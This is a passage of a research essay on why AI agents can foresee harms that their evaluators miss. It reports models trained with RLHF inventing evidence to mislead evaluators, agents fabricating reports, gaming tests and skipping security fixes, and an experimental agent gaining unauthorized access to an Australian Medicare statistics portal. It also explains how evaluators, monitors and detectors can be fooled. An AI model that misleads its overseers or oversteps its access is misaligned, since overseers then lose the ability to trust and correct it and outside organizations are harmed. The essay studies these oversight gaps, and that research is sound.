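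For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward after a pilot study in which evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

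| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Across all questions, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

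After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models. Reading the agent's thoughts might solve one-sided ignorance, but it may therefore be hard when nobody designed the misleading behaviour.

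Unlike the user reading the CUDA log, these evaluators could see the whole answer. They missed some relevant facts because they ran out of time or overlooked an error, so the experiment tests unrecognized consequences better than hidden or delayed ones. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The programming result is weaker evidence than the reading result because it rests on ten evaluators and a reward built to imitate a known human shortcut. All the models were small by current standards, and evaluators with an hour per answer might have caught much more.

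Later work has examined whether training also makes models more sensitive to what they think the evaluator wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late versions of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. The researchers led some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and other copies to believe the reverse. They then measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise or fabricated a report. The early version behaved much the same under both beliefs, but the late version was considerably more dishonest when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The agents in Lang and colleagues' model, by contrast, don't need any beliefs about who is judging them.

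## Why an AI can foresee consequences its evaluator cannot

In Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent has an advantage because it sees the whole computer while the evaluator sees only a log. But an agent can have an advantage even if the evaluator sees everything the agent sees. Someone guarding a company's network can record every bit that crosses it and still miss an attack if they don't know what such traffic usually leads to. An agent may have learned this in training. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, discussed online whether an evaluator can close this gap.

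### The argument step by step

1. The value of an action depends on what it leads to, and much of that follows regularities. For example, programs that accept unchecked input tend to get broken into.
2. Training on a very large number of cases makes an agent good at picking up such regularities.
3. The evaluator judges each new case from knowledge that stays roughly fixed.
4. For some actions, the agent therefore expects a different value than the evaluator does.
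5. The reward follows the evaluator's expectation.

Where the two expectations differ, training therefore pushes the agent towards what the evaluator expects to be good, even if the agent could tell that it isn't. In the two-patch example, suppose the evaluator does think of a break-in but puts the chance at 1 percent, while the agent has read hundreds of reports of break-ins and puts it at 10 percent. The evaluator expects a loss of 0.5 and rates the fast patch at 8.5, against 7 for the slow one. The agent expects a loss of 5, so it expects the fast patch to be worth 4. The agent gets 1.5 points more for choosing the fast patch, although it expects that patch to be worth 3 points less than the slow one.

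The gap also harms the company when the agent knows that an action is better than it looks. Suppose the agent has learned from reports of past outages that programs should wait a random time before retrying a failed payment, because thousands of simultaneous retries can overload a server. An evaluator who sees only slower code gives the patch a lower score, and training teaches the agent to leave the delay out. Christiano describes the general problem. If a model could predict good consequences that the evaluator can't, the agent has no reason to use its understanding to bring them about.

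Ratings given on day 1 can't teach an agent that dropping an input check leads to break-ins, because the break-ins come later. The agent has to learn this elsewhere, from the text in its first stage of training or from tasks whose results were visible. Its advantage over its evaluator should therefore be largest for well-documented harms that this particular evaluator doesn't know about, and small for harms that are new to the world. The argument only requires agents to foresee the consequences of some of their possible actions better than their evaluators do, even if they are not good at forecasting world events.

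### Where the extra knowledge comes from

The knowledge an AI absorbs from its training data is the hardest kind to share with evaluators. It is spread across billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can yet read those numbers like a file. Evaluators could in principle study the same documents, but there are too many for anyone to read.

An agent may foresee a consequence because of something it saw while working. For example, an agent that opened 300 files may have found one showing that another program relies on a check the agent deleted. Developers can record every file and tool output the agent saw and give them to the evaluator, whose difficulty is then finding time to read them.

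An agent may also know how it arrived at its answer. In Christiano's example, a buyer who wants original art can't judge a painting without knowing what the painter copied. An evaluator can check which paintings the agent looked up while working, but has no such record of the ones it memorized in training. A similar problem arises when an agent tries many versions of a program and submits one that passes a test. Suppose the test is unreliable, and a faulty version passes it 5 percent of the time. A pass on the first attempt is then good evidence that the program works. But an agent that tries 40 faulty versions has an 87 percent chance that at least one will pass, and an evaluator who sees only that version will be too confident that it works.

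Computing time can matter even when the agent and the evaluator have the same information. Arbital describes an agent that solves a Sudoku puzzle with many possible solutions and submits only part of the grid. A smarter evaluator can find solutions, but most won't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution. Evaluators in training often have less computing time than the agent because developers want to limit the compute used for scoring. Christiano answers that developers can use an evaluator that needs more compute if they consult it less often. If judging an action takes ten times as much compute as choosing it, developers would need to have fewer than one action in ten judged to keep judging from using as much compute as acting.

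Finally, an agent in the middle of a long task may know what it will do next. For example, it might create a temporary administrator account on Monday and intend to delete it on Friday. An evaluator who has to approve Monday's step doesn't know whether Friday's step will follow. Asking the agent for its plan helps only as far as the agent can predict its own behaviour, and the studies of self-prediction described below give reason to doubt that it can.

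### A string that only its maker can judge

Making the evaluator more capable may not solve these problems. Arbital's main example uses a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to undo. SHA-256, a standard one, turns any input into 256 ones and zeros that look random.

Suppose an agent must supply a string of 256 bits. The evaluator will accept any string except one that SHA-256 produces from a short input beginning with 111. The agent can break this rule by writing 111, adding 128 random bits and submitting the SHA-256 of the result. It knows the string is forbidden because it computed the string from such an input. To find out, the evaluator would have to try 2¹²⁸ inputs, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion tries per second. If the agent revealed the 128 bits, an ordinary laptop could confirm the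 violation almost instantly.

The evaluator has to give forbidden and permitted strings the same score, so it can't reward an honest agent without also rewarding a dishonest one. It may know far more than the agent about everything else, but it doesn't know which strings are forbidden. Christiano therefore requires an evaluator to be more capable than the agent in the strong sense of knowing every particular thing the agent knows.

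Arbital also describes a version in which the evaluator wants strings made from inputs beginning with 111. This version is much easier to handle because the agent can prove that it did what the evaluator wanted. A commenter points out that the entry's other two examples differ from each other in the same way.

| Task | What the evaluator wants | What the agent could show |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Sudoku | A part that belongs to a full solution | The full solution, which proves the work good |
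| String, first version | A string made from an input beginning with 111 | The input, which proves the work good |
| String, second version | A string not made from such a short input | At most the input, which proves the work bad |
| Picture of a cat | A picture with no hidden message | At most the message, which proves the work bad |

For the first two tasks, the evaluator can refuse to reward an answer that comes without its proof. For the last two, there is no short proof that an answer is harmless, and an agent that has proof of harm loses reward by revealing it. Most real work combines both kinds of task. A patch's author can time it to prove that it runs faster, but can rarely prove in a few lines that it has no security vulnerabilities.

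Two attempted fixes for the second string task show how specialized a remedy can be. The evaluator can require the agent to generate the string in a provably random way, for instance by supplying the random bits itself. Arbital notes that this doesn't seem to generalize. A legal memo, for example, can't usefully be generated at random. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes a bonus for unpredictability, which is larger when the agent spreads its choices over more options. An agent that always cheats chooses from only 2¹²⁸ inputs, while an honest one chooses from 2²⁵⁶ strings, so the honest one should get the larger bonus. But to calculate the bonus, developers have to estimate how likely the agent was to produce each string, and a second model trained to make that estimate can't tell the forbidden strings from the others any better than the evaluator can.

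The one-way function is an extreme case, because cryptographers designed SHA-256 to leave no trace of its input. Bad software and bad advice usually leave some trace. The example proves that being cleverer doesn't guarantee an evaluator can judge, but we can't infer from it how often a clever evaluator would fail in practice.

### Dai's proposals and Christiano's replies

Dai first asked why the evaluator can't just give a low mark to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. This would limit the agent to the evaluator's level, but he thought that was acceptable because iterated amplification would provide a stronger evaluator in the next round.

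Christiano replied that experience can show that an action has good results even when it is very hard to discover why. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. An evaluator who marks down every unexplained action can never allow one like this. By the time a stronger evaluator can explain it, the agent will have more sophisticated actions that this evaluator can't explain.

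Dai answered that the evaluator could approve an action after seeing that it worked, without being able to explain it. Christiano objected that this brings back the original problem, because the agent may know why something that looks successful isn't. In his example, an agent gets a high reward when its owner appears not to have been attacked, and it may find disabling the alarms easier than stopping attackers. He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" has a clear meaning, since the evaluator understands some consequences of every action but not others.

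Dai's rule works reasonably well where an evaluator can say in advance what needs explaining and has a good alternative. The payments company can reject any unexplained patch that deletes a check, and loses little because it can use the slow patch instead. Christiano is right about work that is valuable because the evaluator couldn't have done or explained it. Applying the rule to that work means losing the benefit, and relaxing the rule brings back the risk.

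Dai next suggested that the agent's advantage was a kind of memory. The agent has incorporated information from all its past cases, while the evaluator starts each case from the same state of knowledge, so perhaps the evaluator should also have access to the training data. Christiano replied that the evaluator might not be able to use the data as effectively, because training extracts patterns that a person's explicit reasoning may miss. He thought access to the data gave some reason to believe the problem might be solvable, but did not justify dismissing it.

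Christiano's reply holds for human evaluators, since a person with ten million old patches on disk still doesn't know which kinds of patch tend to fail. It is less clearly right when the evaluator is a copy of the agent, because the copy has learned from the same training data. Experiments can test whether the copy uses that knowledge when it judges.

Dai also suggested that the agent explain its action to give the evaluator a hint. Christiano raised two problems. One is that an evaluator sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and an agent seeking approval won't provide that reason. A second agent could argue against the first, an arrangement known as debate, but he considered it an open question whether debate works. The other problem is that an agent may know something only through a complicated regularity in its training data, which no hint could convey.

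Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for how informative its explanations are. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out a difficulty when a good explanation lowers the evaluator's opinion of the action. In the two-patch example, the fast patch earns 9 if the agent stays silent about the risk and 4 if it explains it fully, so the agent gains by explaining only if the bonus exceeds 5. Suppose there is little to explain about the slow patch, which earns a bonus of 1 for a total of 8. If the bonus for revealing the danger in the fast patch is 6, the agent does best by submitting that patch with a full explanation, for a total of 10. If the bonus is 4, it does best by submitting the fast patch and saying nothing. No size of bonus for revealing the danger makes it choose the slow patch, because the fast patch already earns 9 without an explanation. The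 larger bonus is still useful because the company learns of the danger and can refuse the patch, but training has rewarded the agent for writing it. The commenter on Arbital makes the same objection more generally, that the agent will choose actions because there is a lot to reveal about them.

Dai then asked whether the problem was specific to AI, since people also repeat what has worked before without knowing why. A network administrator with an imperfect detector might try various defences, find one that fools the detector, and then use it everywhere. Christiano had argued earlier that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they get unlucky or run a very powerful search. Dai's example shows that this isn't always true, but the exception for powerful searches matters more. If one defence in a thousand fools the detector, an administrator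 who tries 20 has about a 2 percent chance of finding one. A training run that tries 100,000 will find about a hundred and reinforce each of them.

### Known harms and unexamined habits

Christiano's alarm-disabling agent seems to have a plan, but training can also favour a harmful habit in an agent without one, as with the fast patch. Consider an agent that often writes software for storing passwords. Good practice is to add random data, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so that a thief who steals the scrambled versions can't look them up in a table prepared in advance. Code without the salt is slightly shorter and still passes the tests, so ratings may well favour it. Training would then have reinforced the habit without the agent ever reasoning about the gap in the evaluator's judgment, so an evaluator who reads the agent's thoughts won't find any thought of exploiting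 it.

Developers could keep earlier versions of the model and check how a habit developed, which is easier than recognizing it in the finished agent. Another reason for optimism is that the training process is much less clever than the model it produces, so the most dangerous attacks on an evaluator should come from the model's own planning. This seems plausible for elaborate attacks, but training could also teach a model to skip a safety step, since that takes no cleverness.

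Recent studies of code suggest that many flaws are ones the agent could recognize but doesn't consider while writing. *SPLASH* (2026), which proposes a method for finding such flaws, uses the example of hashing passwords without a salt. A capable model that writes this code can identify the flaw when asked to review it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to look for security problems in 89 programs that the models had written and that an automatic prover had shown to be vulnerable. The models identified 70 of them as vulnerable. Since every program in this test was flawed, the result doesn't show how often the same models would also call sound code vulnerable, so it may overstate what they know.

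*SecReason* (2026) searched models' written reasoning for security terms. On one set of tasks, between 13 and 36 percent of the programs that worked failed a security test, depending on the model. The reasoning behind these insecure programs mentioned security terms in 17 to 67 percent of cases. A model can mention security without recognizing the particular flaw, and it may also represent things that it doesn't write down. The result therefore can't settle how many of these models knew they were writing insecure code, but it does show that security sometimes came up in their reasoning.

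The remedy depends on what the agent knows. If the agent would recognize the flaw when asked, the evaluator can ask. If the agent knows about the flaw and gains by concealing it, asking isn't enough, and the evaluator again faces the problem of getting an agent to argue against its own work. If nothing in the agent represents the harm, only outside evidence will reveal it.

### Can agents predict whether their own work succeeds?

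The foresight argument assumes that agents know a good deal about the consequences of their actions. The simplest test is to ask them how likely they are to succeed at a task, then check whether they do. A useful measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that an agent gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. An agent can be overconfident on average and still have a high AUROC if it is more confident about the tasks it gets right.

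Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in sequence, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that a model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. On average, a model with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract, and one that accepted every contract would earn nothing. GPT-4.1 kept overestimating itself and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and did better, mainly because it became more cautious. Its ability to tell which tasks it could solve didn't improve.

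In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software repair tasks and estimated their chances of success after every step. Only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than at the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This weakens the idea that an agent has reliable inside knowledge of its later steps.

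In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three more capable models on 100 harder repair tasks. A separate instance of the same model made each estimate, and it could access the program's files but not run tests. Some instances made their estimates before the work, and others did so after seeing the finished patch. In a variant of the post-patch estimates, the researchers told the instance to look for bugs first.

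| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the patch | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch seems to have made the reviewers slightly worse at predicting success. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the first instance gave a 45 percent chance of success because the task required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The second, which saw a sensible patch, gave 82 percent, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences between the methods is statistically significant on its own, though the first instance's estimates were better for all three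 models.

These results bear directly on Dai's idea of an evaluator with the agent's training data. The reviewer had the same training as the author and could read the same files, but it could barely tell good patches from bad ones. Unlike the author, it had not written the patch and could not run it. In *Broken by Default*, however, the models recognized most of the flaws in their own code when researchers asked them to review it for security problems. Shared training may therefore help an evaluator more when it is told what kind of problem to look for, though the two results aren't directly comparable, because every program in the *Broken by Default* test was flawed.

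Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered its confidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex the drop was the same for good and bad patches. Developers could get that benefit more easily by comparing past estimates with results and lowering all new estimates accordingly. For the other two models, confidence fell further on the patches that failed, which suggests that the instruction drew out some information about which patches would fail, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

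Agents seem to know least about the consequences that evaluators also struggle to see. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business software. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was correct. Errors in its code produced error messages, but choices that broke company policy usually produced none. In one task, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code to follow it. The paper suggests that training on code teaches agents to treat a program that runs as a completed task. If so, the lack of feedback that leaves the evaluator uninformed also limits what the agent learns.

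A model may register more internally than it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict task success from the internal activity of three small coding models during tasks of up to ten turns. A classifier that read the model's state at each action reached an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. The best predictor used internal activity in all nine combinations of model and task type.

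That is evidence that the models contain the information, though they may not use it, and the classifiers may partly be detecting which tasks are hard. The classifiers also predict whether a program passes its tests minutes later, which is much easier to learn than whether an intruder will exploit it next year. To build such a classifier for delayed harms, developers would need a large set of past actions whose later consequences they already know.

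## Code that passes its tests and fails later

Software has a long public record of harmful flaws that people found only after release. Developers usually release a fix for a security flaw, and public databases list the flaw under a standard type. Researchers can then go back to the version that people accepted at the time. They have turned several hundred of these cases into tasks for coding agents, which makes AI-written code the best-measured case of consequences that evaluators miss.

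### One missing check

LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server, can fetch a model from an address that a user supplies. The address may point to a file on the server's own disk. The safe version of the code finds the file the address leads to, then checks that it is inside the models folder. Without that check, a user can make the server return other files on its disk.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed this part of LocalAI and asked six models to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. None of the models included the check. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a version that passed all 12 functional tests and failed all 11 security tests.

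A functional test supplies an address that an ordinary user might enter and confirms that the right content arrives. The code handles every such address the same way with or without the security check, so a thousand more such tests would not reveal that the check is missing. To find the flaw, a tester has to request a file that no ordinary user would want and see whether the program refuses.

Some flaws don't change the program's output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django, a widely used web framework. For accounts without a usable password, the agent's code returns "no" immediately, while the safe version first does a dummy calculation that takes as long as a real check. Both versions give the correct answer, but the difference in timing can reveal to an outsider which usernames exist.

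Agents often test their own work before submitting it, and these tests tend to miss the same flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its LocalAI code only on sample files inside the models folder. On another task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote 33 checks for a program that imports settings from an uploaded archive. Kimi K3 found and fixed a bug that would have made the program report success for a corrupt archive. But it never tried a malicious archive, and its code failed all four hidden security tests, which used such archives.

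### Scoring function and security separately

BaxBench (2025) contains 392 tasks, each requiring a model to write the complete server side of a web application. The tasks cover 28 applications in 14 programming frameworks. Graders run functional tests on the finished application and also attack it.

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from the history of real Python projects. They found changes that fixed a security flaw, went back to the version just before each fix, and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. An agent then has to write the feature from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. The original code must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed code must pass both. SusVibes has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness.

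Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, LSCBench, in a similar way from 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability has three tasks, in which the agent rewrites about one function, the whole files that contained the flaw, or a larger part of the program.

The table gives the results for LSCBench and for SusVibes with SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model read files and run commands. We calculated the last column from the other two.

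| Benchmark | Model | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are secure | Working solutions that have the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| SusVibes | Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| SusVibes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
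| LSCBench | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| LSCBench | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| LSCBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| LSCBench | Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

An evaluator who accepted everything that passed the functional tests would accept a known flaw about three to four times in every five. These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers chose only features where someone had already introduced a security flaw. The original versions of these features would therefore score zero for security, so the benchmarks can't show that agents write less secure code than people. The security tests mainly check for the flaw each task is built around, so a solution that passes them may have others.

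Results on other tasks can be much better. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. The code worked in 94.2 percent of attempts, and it both worked and was secure in 86.7 percent, so only about 8 percent of the working solutions had a security flaw that the tests could find. Wu and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 5.5, and they deliberately favoured cases with large fixes in large programs, so the gap could come from the model or the tasks.

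SusVibes allows a better comparison over time because Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, has rerun it with newer models. According to Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark*, Claude Code produced working solutions for 45.3 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 78.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. Solutions that were also secure rose from 6.1 to 10.6 percent of tasks. About 86 percent of working solutions had the flaw both times, so the newer model's working code was no more likely to be secure.

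Claude Opus 4.8 first seemed to break this pattern, when 80.7 percent of its solutions worked and 23.5 percent were also secure. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* withdrew the result as inflated by recall, since the fixes in SusVibes are public and a model may remember them. Memory can also lower a score. Security experts who read failed attempts on LSCBench found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the flaw. This may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did better on larger tasks, where less of the original code remained to lead it back to the flaw. Its solutions worked and were secure in 20.0 percent of the smallest tasks and 30.7 percent of the largest.

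The type of flaw matters more than the model. Across all six models, 34.3 percent of attempts on memory errors worked and were secure, compared with 0.7 percent for flaws that reveal information to the wrong person and 2.4 percent for flaws like LocalAI's, where a server fetches something it shouldn't. Wu and colleagues explain that a careful programmer prevents many memory errors out of habit, for example by stopping a loop when a list is empty. But a server's owner decides which files it may hand out, and that decision isn't written anywhere in the function.

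### After the merge

Benchmarks end when the agent submits its work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that common benchmarks score success in controlled runs and don't track what happens to accepted code in an active project. In such a project, a maintainer usually evaluates the code next and decides whether to merge it (add it to the project's main version).

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The Decoder, a news site, reports that four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. Many rejections were for functional errors, where the patch didn't fix the underlying problem, rather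 than style.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the reference patches, which people had written for the same problems, so METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 68 percent. An acceptance rate of 34 percent, for example, would count as 50 percent. METR does not claim that the agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, since better prompting might help. Most of the faults in this study were of the unrecognized kind, and an evaluator who understood the project could see them on the first day.

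Other problems build up as a project grows. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and compared how they changed with how other projects changed over the same period. The amount of code added rose by about 28.6 percent on average, but the only significant gain in speed came in the first two months. Warnings from tools that scan code for likely problems rose by 30.3 percent and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41.6 percent, and these increases lasted. A manager who judged Cursor after two months by the amount of new code would have seen a gain that soon disappeared. However, warnings and complexity are only signs of trouble, and the tools have changed a great deal since then.

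He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used the same method inside a company and found less cause for concern. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, developers were proposing 44.3 changes a month on average, up from 21.2, and AI had written about 90 percent of them.

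Two measures suggest that the AI's code was not failing soon after merging. The share of changes that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) declined slightly, and after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the next 7 or 14 days than to propose a new feature. Developers' output also kept growing for at least nine months after they started using AI, which is hard to reconcile with the brief gain in the Cursor study. The company may be unusual, since it set no limits on AI spending. The gain was also small and not statistically significant in its older code.

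These measures detect failures that someone notices quickly. In the two-patch example, the missing input check has a 10 percent chance of causing a break-in within a year, so a 14-day window would catch the break-in about once in 250 times. The share of the company's changes that a person reviewed also fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while automatic AI reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. A flat revert rate could therefore mean that the code is as good as before or that fewer people notice when it isn't. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and they interpret the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

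### What the model knew

A flaw in an agent's code doesn't show whether the agent could have avoided it. The agent may lack the skill to write the safe version. It may have the skill but overlook the problem while writing. Or it may lack a fact that only the program's owner has, such as who is allowed to see a file.

To help separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues gave four of the models all 450 tasks again, adding one sentence that asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The sentence didn't specify which flaw to avoid or how, so any improvement had to come from what the model already knew.

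| Model | Works and is secure, without reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder | Works, without reminder | Works, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73.6% | 70.4% |

So on about a fifth of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had knowledge that it didn't use until it was reminded about security. The reminder barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results, so that model either lacked the knowledge or needed more than a reminder. Even with the reminder, 47 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions still had the flaw. Every model still did poorly on flaws that reveal information and flaws like LocalAI's, as we'd expect if avoiding them requires knowing the owner's policy. A human programmer could ask the owner, but the researchers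 had disabled the agents' tools for asking questions.

Zhao and colleagues found a smaller effect with an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet. With their ordinary instructions, which included a general reminder about security, 11.8 percent of solutions worked and were secure. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised this to only 15.1 percent. When the agent instead began by choosing the types it thought relevant from the full list, about seven per task, the figure was 14.5 percent. Even where its code worked but had the flaw, it had picked 56 percent of the types that applied, compared with about 9 percent for random picks. Because the agent often identified the right weakness and still wrote it into the code, the failures look more like a lack of skill than a lapse of attention.

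A model can also have the skill but use it inconsistently. Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 57 of the 150 LSCBench vulnerabilities in at least one of the three task sizes, but for only 18 in all three. In some of the failures the code did not work, and some of the successes may have been luck, but a model that reliably applied what it knew should show a smaller gap.

Kimi K3 provides the clearest evidence of a model disregarding what it knew. When its own tests revealed a security anomaly, it sometimes decided against fixing it, in one case because "the test is too strict". It seems to have treated the task description as a complete list of what it had to do. Nothing in the experts' account suggests that it was trying to hide a flaw.

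*Broken by Default* found that models reviewing their own vulnerable programs can apply some of the knowledge they didn't use when writing them. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* tested SecGent, a system that uses self-evaluation, on the same 48 tasks as Claude Code, with both using Sonnet 5.5.

| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, told to check that the code works | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
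| Claude Code, also told to make it secure | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The general instruction made the code more secure but broke some of it, so the combined score hardly moved. SecGent made the code more secure with almost no loss of function. The size of that advantage is uncertain because SecGent's own developers ran the comparison, and it covered only 48 tasks.

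A second model may catch flaws that the first one misses. On LSCBench, the best single model wrote working and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six models did so for 198. None of the six solved the other 252. However, a model that can write a safe version won't necessarily spot a flaw in code it didn't write.

If developers trained an agent only on functional tests, the two versions of the LocalAI code would earn the same reward, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the check. Training would discourage such checks only if they made code fail the tests more often, and the evidence on that is mixed. The security instruction lowered the share of working code by 5 points for Claude Code, and choosing the relevant weaknesses first lowered it by 7 points for Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes, but the reminder on LSCBench had little effect. Wu and colleagues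 suspect that the emphasis on training agents to pass tests helps to explain why agents rarely anticipate misuse. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro produced twice as many working solutions as Gemini 2.5 Pro with SWE-agent, but that its solutions were less often secure on the tasks that all four models in the study solved (21.4 percent against 30.4 percent, averaged over three frameworks). This comparison can't establish the cause, since the two models may differ in much besides the tests they trained on.

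## Agent actions on outside systems found weeks later

The flawed code in those benchmarks could do harm only if someone released it and someone else attacked it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that their developers were still testing or training did harm on other organizations' computers. These incidents are examples of the out-of-view case in the five-way division above, and company reports and an Australian parliamentary inquiry give dates for them.

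### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to use published statistics to answer research questions like those users might ask. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's description of one task, researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then gained unauthorized access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia website about the country's public health insurance, where it retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed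 anyone's medical records.

This happened on June 18, or before dawn on June 19 in Canberra. Services Australia didn't notice. OpenAI found out only because it searched its records of earlier runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. The search covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to August 11.

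OpenAI took another month to tell Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff at Services Australia saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15 and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived, and the public found out two weeks after it arrived.

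Despite the month of checking, the email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), quoted by IT-Online, lists credentials among what the agent retrieved. At the inquiry's hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

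### Six runs in 141,006

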